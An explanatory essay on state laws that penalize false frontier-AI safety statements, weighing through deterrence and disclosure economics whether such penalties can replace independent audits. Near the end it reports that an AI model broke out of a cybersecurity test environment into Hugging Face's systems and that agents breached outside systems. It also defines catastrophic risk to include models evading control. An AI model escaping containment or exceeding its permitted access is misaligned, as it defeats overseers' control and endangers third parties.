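# Can penalties for false safety statements replace independent checks of frontier AI?

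## Which false safety statements are AI developers forbidden to make?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and publish accounts of the results. In 2025 California banned frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such dangers. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same rule, and their laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

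Most of the evidence in a published account comes from the company that wrote it. One remedy is an independent check, meaning testing or inspection by someone the developer does not control, with access to the model or the company's records. Another is to punish false statements. Some people argue that punishment is enough, because a company that would be penalized for lying has a reason to tell the truth, so readers can rely on its word without an independent check. How strong that argument is depends first on which statements the law covers, who can enforce it and how severe the penalties are.

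### What developers publish

A safety statement is any public or official claim by a developer about its models' risks, its tests or its safeguards. Most of these claims appear in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, the developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. When it releases a model, the developer publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, with the model's test results and a description of its safeguards.

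Safety frameworks and system cards both began as voluntary practices. Anthropic told California lawmakers in a letter that it already published a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis dated September 11. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they may include in the system card.

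Two examples from 2025 illustrate such statements. Both come from an earlier analysis of the same bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of July 16. Google reported in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and that later revisions might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI reported in its card for o3 and o4-mini that several biology tests indicated the models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Each company was measuring its own models against its own threshold. The committee also complained that cards vary widely in detail, which can falsely suggest to readers that one model is safer than another. Readers can get this impression even if every sentence in the cards is true.

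### California's rule, clause by clause

The rule is part of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

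The first ban applies to every frontier developer, large or not. It forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that the developer's models pose, or about how the developer manages that risk. This includes claims about safeguards, such as a claim that a filter blocks requests for weapon-making instructions. The ban covers statements in general, not just the documents that the Act requires, so read literally it extends to blog posts and interviews.

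The subject matter is much narrower. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
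- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would normally fall outside this ban, even if millions of people relied on it.

The second ban applies only to large frontier developers, who may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, and the Act prescribes no particular standard of testing, so a company can limit what this ban covers by promising little. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, so a large developer that skips a promised test and then reports having run it breaks two rules.

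The Act does not define "materially". In ordinary legal use, a fact is material if a reasonable reader would weigh it in deciding what to do. A system card that reports 412 test questions when there were 415 is false, but hardly anyone would act differently on learning the right number. The card would be materially false if it put the model below the company's danger threshold when the tests put it above.

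A statement can also be accurate word for word and still give a false impression because it omits a fact. Suppose a developer writes that its model failed every task in a test of weapons knowledge, but omits that the testers used a version trained to refuse such questions. Readers will conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, when the test showed only that it refused to answer. The ban is harder to apply to complete silence, because a violation requires a statement. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

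Both bans exempt a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Because both conditions must hold, the exemption does not cover a sincere belief with no reasonable basis or a plausible statement meant to deceive. It does protect a company that ran a sensible test, reported it honestly and turned out to be wrong. How much else it protects will depend on what courts consider reasonable, and they have little guidance. During consultations on California's policy, commenters pointed to a lack of standards for evaluating models.

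A large frontier developer that breaks either ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the first ban but not to this fine. The Act leaves open whether a company that repeats one false claim in a system card, a framework and a press release has committed one violation or three.

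Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to administer and enforce a July 2025 draft of the bill. The Act leaves other laws in place, so a false safety statement may also violate securities or consumer protection law.

### How the audit went out and the exception came in

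SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor to assess their compliance, and would have let the attorney general request unredacted records. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in a June 2025 report.

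Wiener took up that phrase. In July 2025 he announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that SB 53 would now require the largest companies to disclose their safety protocols. Until then the bill had dealt with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. The July 8 text already banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It had no good-faith exception or audit duty, and it left the penalty amount blank.

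A week later, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit duty. Its July analysis compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and concluded that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Under the committee's amendments, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol, and on any passages too unclear to judge compliance against. Identifying unclear passages matters because it is very hard to prove that a company lied about keeping a vague promise. The same amendments extended the ban on false statements to cover statements about compliance with the protocol.

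Amendments of September 5 deleted all the audit provisions, added the good-faith exception and replaced the scale of penalties. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) that the bill had come back because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. The committee's September analysis lists the changes as responses to opponents' concerns.

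That analysis and San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* both describe the new penalty as a cut from $10 million to $1 million. The highest possible penalty did fall by that much, but the July amendments had reserved $10 million for repeat violations of the most serious kind, and the maximum for lesser violations rose.

| Type of violation | Maximum in the July 2025 amendments | Maximum as enacted |
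|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and creating such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and creating such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the July scale, a company that knowingly published a false statement without creating a material risk of serious harm would have owed at most $100,000. It could now owe up to $1 million. The final text dropped the heavier penalty for a company that repeatedly lies about something dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The enacted law gives no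 such period.

The September amendments also reduced what a developer must put in writing. The July text would have required a developer to state how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments and, if it used outside evaluators, to disclose how much access they had, whether they were independent and what limits it placed on their freedom to publish. The enacted law requires summaries of the assessments and their results, and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Without making a false statement, a developer can now leave out most of the details that would help a reader judge a test.

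By September, supporters of the bill were interpreting "trust, but verify" differently. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 put the principle into practice through disclosure, without prescriptive technical mandates. The committee had argued in July that disclosure also needed an outside check. The enacted law doesn't require an outsider to verify a safety statement before the public relies on it. The attorney general can challenge the statement afterwards, perhaps with help from an employee protected by the whistleblower provisions.

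### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. According to National Law Review, the original version banned *knowingly* false or materially misleading statements and omissions, and only in documents produced under the Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, uses California's wording almost exactly. It broadens the ban by covering statements made anywhere and dropping the word "knowingly", but narrows it by no longer expressly mentioning omissions and by adding a good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million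 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its bans and exception again match California's, but Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties equal to New York's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the attorney general can enforce them.

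| Law | Materially false or misleading statements it forbids | Good-faith exception | Maximum civil penalty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | On catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also on following their framework | Yes | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
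| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |

The European Union's AI Act provides for fines when a developer gives incorrect or misleading information to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The American bans also cover what a developer tells the public.

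## How could a penalty for lying do the work of a check?

A penalty can replace an independent check only if a company loses more by lying than it gains, and readers of its safety statements know this.

### The price of a lie

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic calculation. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. He meant this to cover white-collar offenses and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. Suppose an offense brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the chance of punishment is p. The offender's expected utility is then

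p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U(x) is how much the offender values having x. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected punishment.

For a false safety statement, let G be what the company gains by lying instead of telling the truth, such as revenue from a model it would otherwise have had to delay. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and the company is punished for it. Punishment has two parts: the fine, F, and all the other losses that follow exposure, R, such as departing customers, private lawsuits and a lower share price. Lying does not pay when

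p(F + R) ≥ G

Suppose that a lie is worth $100 million, that one lie in ten is punished, and that the fine is California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. To deter the lie, the fine and the other losses (F + R) must total at least $1 billion. The fine supplies a thousandth of that, so the other losses must come to at least $999 million. The table shows how the required total changes with the detection probability.

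| Detection probability | Total loss needed to deter a $100 million lie | Part that must come from losses other than a $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $9.999 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $999 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $199 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $99 million |

These figures are only illustrative, but the formula explains why someone might consider replacing inspectors with penalties. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion deters a company that cares only about average profit just as well as a certain loss of $100 million, and the state saves money by catching only one liar in ten. In *Law, public enforcement of*, the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace to Becker the idea that a government able to choose both the fine and the detection probability saves money by setting the fine as high as possible and looking for violations less often. California's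 legislators instead lowered the maximum fine when they removed the audit.

Punishing a false statement can require a much smaller penalty than making the company pay after a disaster, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it. Suppose a lie adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $10 million. If the state caught every such lie, a $10 million penalty would equal the expected harm. A penalty that applied only after a catastrophe would have to be $1 billion, and for a larger disaster the company might not have the money. Polinsky and Shavell give limited assets as one reason to punish a dangerous act instead of its result.

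Courts also make mistakes, and mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. If a court clears a liar, the expected punishment for lying falls. If it punishes a truthful company, lying adds less to the risk of punishment because honest companies face that risk too. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the extra punishment a company can expect for lying is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If courts clear 20% of the liars and punish 10% of the truthful companies that come before them, the factor is 0.7, and the total loss needed in the example rises from $1 billion to about $1.43 billion.

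### Why a reader might believe an unchecked claim

Without a penalty, developers would call their models safe whether or not they were, and readers would learn nothing from the claim. Suppose instead that the penalty for lying is large enough, and readers know it. A developer with a safe model can call it safe at almost no risk, but one that knows its model is dangerous should expect to lose at least as much as it gains by making the same claim. Readers can then learn something from the claim, because a developer has little reason to make it falsely.

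Warranties work in a similar way. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs a maker of good cars less than a maker of bad ones, because good cars break down less often. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that rational buyers would treat anything short of a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, even if there were only one seller. A law against false safety statements attaches a kind of warranty to every such statement, whether or not the developer wants to give one.

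A penalty works only if someone can find out that the claim was false. A car owner notices when the car breaks down, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may show no outward sign of it for years. The claim must also be specific enough to test. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our safeguards are robust" is closer to the doctor's boast, whereas someone who can see the questions and the answers can check the claim "Our model answered 12% of these 400 questions correctly."

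### What silence can reveal

A developer that cannot safely lie might prefer to say nothing. According to the economic theory of disclosure, silence may not help it much.

Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie but may leave a box unlabeled. A seller with 100 apples will label the box, because that brings the highest price. Buyers can then infer that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to label the box too. The same reasoning applies to every lower number, so buyers should assume that an unlabeled box is empty. They can also infer that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

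In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Buyers assume anything he withholds is unfavorable, so his best response is to disclose everything that matters to them. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports his most favorable results, and sensible buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A reader could treat a system card the same way. If a developer ran 40 tests and features five, the reader should assume that the other 35 went no better than the weakest of the five.

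If this theory held for AI, a ban on lying would lead developers to volunteer their results, because they would fear what readers would conclude from silence. Grossman argued that where disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it adds nothing useful to a law against lying, though he urged "extreme caution" in extending that conclusion to costly disclosure.

But both models assume that sellers cannot lie. Grossman supposed that anyone could verify a statement for free after the sale, and Milgrom let buyers verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know." The theory therefore assumes that someone catches every lie, which is what a penalty for lying is supposed to achieve. It also requires readers to know how much the seller knows. If a system card omits a test of virus design, readers can't tell whether the developer is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Milgrom suggested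 modeling a salesman who holds an unknown amount of data, but left that for later work.

A seller who reports everything truthfully can still steer the buyer by choosing what to measure, and AI developers design many of their own tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who must report an investigation's full results but may design the investigation. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best design implicates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. That is 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor wins twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants without lying or hiding anything, even though the judge knows how the investigation works.

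### Who has argued for relying on penalties

In July 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* called for the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards and to certify that they were following the frameworks. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal did not require outside testing.

Anthropic listed the ban under whistleblower protection. It reasoned that laws already protect employees who report certain violations, but may not protect an employee who exposes a false statement that was legal. Making the lie unlawful would make those protections apply. In the formula, the ban creates a fine and also raises the detection probability, because the people most likely to know that a statement is false work at the company that made it. This is probably the best answer to the objection that outsiders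 cannot see what a developer is hiding, but it works only if someone inside knows that the statement is false.

The company also wanted enforcement to concentrate on "purposeful misconduct". California's ban goes further and can also reach careless statements.

One argument for penalizing false statements rather than mandating tests is speed. Anthropic wrote that agreed standards and comprehensive evaluation methods could take months or years to develop, and that governments needed something in the meantime. It also warned that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a test written into law could be obsolete before anyone enforced it. A ban on false statements applies to whatever the developer reports, so it does not depend on any particular test and covers results from methods developed after the law passed.

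A related worry is that a mandatory test adopted too early could lock in a bad measure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for requiring disclosure and incident reports rather than approval before release. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior, and that the disclosures will give policymakers the information they need to write better rules.

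Cost matters to both companies and governments. Anthropic wanted light requirements and exemptions for smaller developers. Prosecuting an occasional lie would probably cost the state less than inspecting every model.

Outside testing can also create more possible sources of leaks. A company can black out sensitive passages in a published document, as Anthropic's proposal allowed, but an outside tester may need access to the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards removed.

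Others have combined disclosure with different kinds of accountability after the fact. The policy writer Dean Ball drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), that paired transparency rules with a stronger role for the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue for negligence. He also proposed a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to create a level playing field by turning voluntary commitments into law. Without such a law, a developer that reports a worrying result could lose business to a competitor that conceals one.

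None of these proposals treats a penalty as proof that a model is safe. Anthropic called its plan an interim step, and Reason expected the rules to change as evidence came in. They did not claim that penalties make checks unnecessary, but a law that bans lies without requiring a check leaves readers of safety statements relying on that claim in practice.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) doubts even the weaker claim. It argues that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards, or rules about how safe a product must be. Its examples are financial disclosures, which did not prevent the 2008 crash, and nutrition labels, which have not solved obesity. These are loose comparisons, since a nutrition label can be accurate and still not change what people eat. But they point to a gap in the case for penalties. SB 53 punishes a developer for misdescribing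 a dangerous model but sets no level of danger at which the developer must withhold it.

### What a perfect penalty would leave undetected

Even if the penalty stopped all developers from lying, readers could still wrongly believe that a model was safe, because its developer might be wrong too.

Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe, but developers call all 100 safe. The chance that a model with the label is safe is 80 in 100, the same as without the label, so the label gives a reader no information.

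With the perfect penalty in place, developers who know their models are unsafe stop calling them safe. If half of the 20 developers of unsafe models know about the danger, this removes ten false labels. The other ten believe their models are safe and keep saying so. That leaves 90 labeled models, of which 80 are safe. Readers' confidence in a labeled model rises from 80% to about 89%, but one labeled model in nine is still dangerous.

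Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the general result:

P(safe, given the label) = s / (s + (1 − s) × u)

Here s is the share of all models that are safe, and u is the share of unsafe models whose developers do not know they are unsafe. When s is 80%, the best result deterrence can achieve depends only on u.

| Unsafe models whose developers do not know | Chance that a labeled model is safe, if nobody lies |
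|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 84% |
| All | 80% |

A perfect penalty for lying would make checks unnecessary if every developer knew the truth about its own models, but it would not help readers learn which models were safe if no developer knew. People who disagree about whether penalties are enough may therefore be disagreeing about how well developers understand their models.

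Developers can misjudge a model because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to get the model to show its full ability. A team might give a model one try at each task, without software tools, and honestly report that it failed. A user who later gives the same model better tools and 50 tries might succeed. Raising the fine for lying from $1 million to $1 billion would not have corrected the team's report, because the team was already being honest.

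The threat of a penalty might have made the team more careful. California's exception covers only statements that were both sincere and reasonable, so a sincere developer that barely tested its model could still owe a penalty. If the threat led to better testing that exposed the danger in four of the ten misjudged models, readers would see 86 labels, and their confidence would rise to 93%. The other six developers would have tested sensibly and still reached the wrong answer. A penalty depends on whether a developer was honest and careful, but an independent check can also test whether the result was right, although outside testers make mistakes too.

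A legislature could drop the exception and punish every false statement, however reasonable. If the label were worth $100 million to a developer and the expected penalty for a wrong one were $1 billion, the developer would use the label only if it thought the chance of being wrong was 10% or less. Readers who saw the label would learn that the developer was at least 90% confident, but a bad test could make a developer that confident when it was wrong.

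Anthropic has since changed its position. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) kept the ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements and proposed fines that grow with a company's global revenue. Anthropic also wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and asked for a law requiring developers to bring in at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and would publish any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions about risk. In another 2026 post, Anthropic said transparency alone was no longer enough because the most powerful models were advancing so fast. It still said there was no mature evaluation industry, and it wanted governments to help build one.

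## How likely is a false statement to be caught, and would the penalty hurt?

The size of the penalty needed to deter a lie depends on how likely the lie is to be caught, but nobody has measured how many false safety statements AI developers make or how many are discovered. The closest evidence comes from financial fraud, where companies also report on themselves and face punishment for lying.

### How much corporate fraud goes unseen

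Researchers can count only the frauds that have been exposed, so it is hard to estimate what share of all frauds these represent. To address this problem, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, studied the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients quickly came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who did not want to be blamed for earlier fraud, while journalists and investors searched the same companies for similar scandals.

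The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. Suppose that the two groups had been equally dishonest, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. Then

detection probability = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

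For example, if fraud was discovered at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, two-thirds of the fraud at the other companies must have stayed hidden.

The best estimate was that one fraud in three comes to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This estimate combines frauds exposed through auditors with corrections to published accounts. Other measures gave higher figures, at 47% for fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits and 52% for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

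The assumption of equal dishonesty is fairly well supported. Andersen's clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse, and the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud again in 2004–2006. The assumption that scrutiny exposed all fraud is surely too strong, and if some stayed hidden even at former Andersen clients, the true detection probability is below one-third. "Fraud" here means alleged misconduct, since the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive.

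If the probability of detection is one-third, a company that would gain $100 million from a lie must expect to lose $300 million if caught, or the penalty won't deter it. Across the confidence interval for that probability, the required loss ranges from about $222 million to $417 million. A single $1 million fine is less than half a percent of even the lower figure.

The chance of catching a false safety statement is probably lower than one-third. Public companies follow common accounting rules, and an outside auditor examines their accounts every year. In most places, safety tests have neither common rules nor a yearly outside audit. But people who work on AI safety may be more willing to speak up than the average accountant, because they may believe that lives are at stake.

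### Who exposes it

An earlier study by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. The economists read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
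| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for health or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lawyers in private suits | 3% |

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and others exposed the rest. The study may undercount the cases that employees exposed, because it credited the press when an article named no source, even if an employee had tipped off the reporter.

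Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to look for it. But people who know about a fraud don't always report it. Of the employees who reported fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many said they would not report fraud again.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, and the federal False Claims Act gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections Congress gave whistleblowers after Enron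 had any effect. Their data ended in 2004, soon after those protections began, so they could have missed a slower effect.

### Who could expose a false safety statement

In AI too, employees are the best hope of catching a false statement, since some of them run the tests and see the results. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, such as a materially false safety statement. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who spotted the same false statement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the Act protects too few people and too few kinds of disclosure.

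SB 53 gives whistleblowers no reward. When whistleblowers' information leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. A single maximum fine under SB 53 is exactly $1 million, so it would not qualify. Even if California copied the SEC's percentages and waived the minimum, an employee could receive at most $300,000 from that fine.

The employee could lose far more than that. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Equity is a large part of pay at many AI companies, and employees can often sell it only in sales that the company controls.

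AI employees may be able to use the SEC's whistleblower award program when a false claim also breaks securities law, as National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes. Some OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their contracts made them give up any award, according to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, an article from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. An SEC rule prohibits imposing an agreement that impedes reporting, even if the company never enforces it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy that rule for AI, because employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable will still obey it.

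Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would let employees punished for whistleblowing win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A separate Senate bill on whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House's floor list for November 30, according to Newsroom America.

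Grassley's bill would give employees only limited help in exposing false safety statements. It protects reports of serious danger and of violations of federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that reporting a violation of California's or New York's AI law would not be protected on that basis alone. To be protected, an employee who reported a false system card would therefore have to show that the falsehood broke a federal law or concealed a serious danger. The bill also offers whistleblowers no monetary awards, as CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes.

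The bill also leaves out the staff of independent organizations that test models before release. These testers do not work for the developer, and often do not work for a paid contractor of the developer either. Yet Gitau and colleagues observe that they are well placed to notice when a company has published only some of its results, or designed a test that would predictably understate a model's ability.

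Another proposal, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could suspend the state bans on false safety statements.

Outside researchers who have access only to the released model can expose some falsehoods. If a developer claims that a filter blocks all requests for weapon-making instructions, a researcher can try to get past it. But the researcher cannot examine an earlier version that the developer tested without safeguards, or read the records of that test. Companies can also close a researcher's account for breaking their terms of service, and Sayidali and colleagues fear they might do so after an inconvenient finding.

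State attorneys general can subpoena internal records, as California's has done with OpenAI. This lets them see evidence that outsiders never do, but they first need a reason to ask for it. The SEC, a specialist agency with thousands of staff, exposed only 7% of the frauds in the study. California expected to need eight people to administer and enforce an earlier draft of SB 53, so its attorney general will probably depend on tips.

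Accidents can reveal a danger that no insider has reported. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lau and colleagues report that in September AI companies disclosed further cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Investigators can compare such an event with what the developer had said about the model's abilities and safeguards.

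A developer can misstate a risk for years without an accident. If a false statement hides a 1% chance of catastrophe and only the catastrophe would expose it, the chance of catching it is at most 1%, and the penalty would come after the harm.

### What exposure costs beyond the fine

Companies caught misstating their finances usually lose far more in market value than they pay in legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as news of the misconduct came out.

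About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated, so it wasn't punishment. Another 9% reflected expected fines and settlements. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, which is the fall in future profits that investors expected once customers, suppliers and lenders demanded better terms or went elsewhere. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties.

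These numbers support the case for relying on penalties. Two-thirds of a 38% loss is about 25% of a company's value. If a false system card did the same damage to a developer worth $100 billion, the developer would lose $25 billion. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected loss would be more than $8 billion, which would far outweigh a $100 million gain from lying, even without a fine.

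However, the sample contains only companies that the authorities caught, and Karpoff and colleagues warn that they can't say how large legal penalties should be without knowing how many escaped. Accounting fraud also deceives the people who set the share price, while a false statement about catastrophic risk may mainly endanger people who have no dealings with the developer.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices reacted to British enforcement announcements between 2001 and early 2011. British regulators then said nothing in public about a case until they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors learned everything at once. This makes the market's reaction easier to interpret than in the United States, where news of a case often comes out gradually over several years.

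Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines on average, but only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors. When it hurt third parties, such as the victims of money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Customers have a reason to leave a bank that cheated its clients, but they may stay with one that handled criminals' money. Similarly, the investment firm Mirova summarizes a study of environmental violations in which expected legal penalties accounted for most of the shareholders' losses, and reputational losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

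In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties where third parties are the victims. The state AI laws concern that sort of harm. Someone killed by a weapon that a criminal built with a model's help was probably not the developer's customer. California's small maximum fine would have to provide more of the deterrence in such cases.

Some developers may still have a lot of reputation to lose. Karpoff and colleagues found larger losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that business partners trust but can't enforce in court. A developer that wins customers and recruits researchers by promising to be careful may fit that description. A bank that used a model to write software would also care if the model's developer had lied about protections against cyberattacks, because the bank could be attacked.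 But if the developer had understated the model's hacking ability, the truth might attract some customers, since the same skill makes a model useful for finding and fixing flaws.

Armour and colleagues found no relation between the size of a fine and the reputational loss, so multiplying California's fine by nine would not predict the total loss. A $1 million fine could accompany a very large reputational loss or none.

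### How far does $1 million go?

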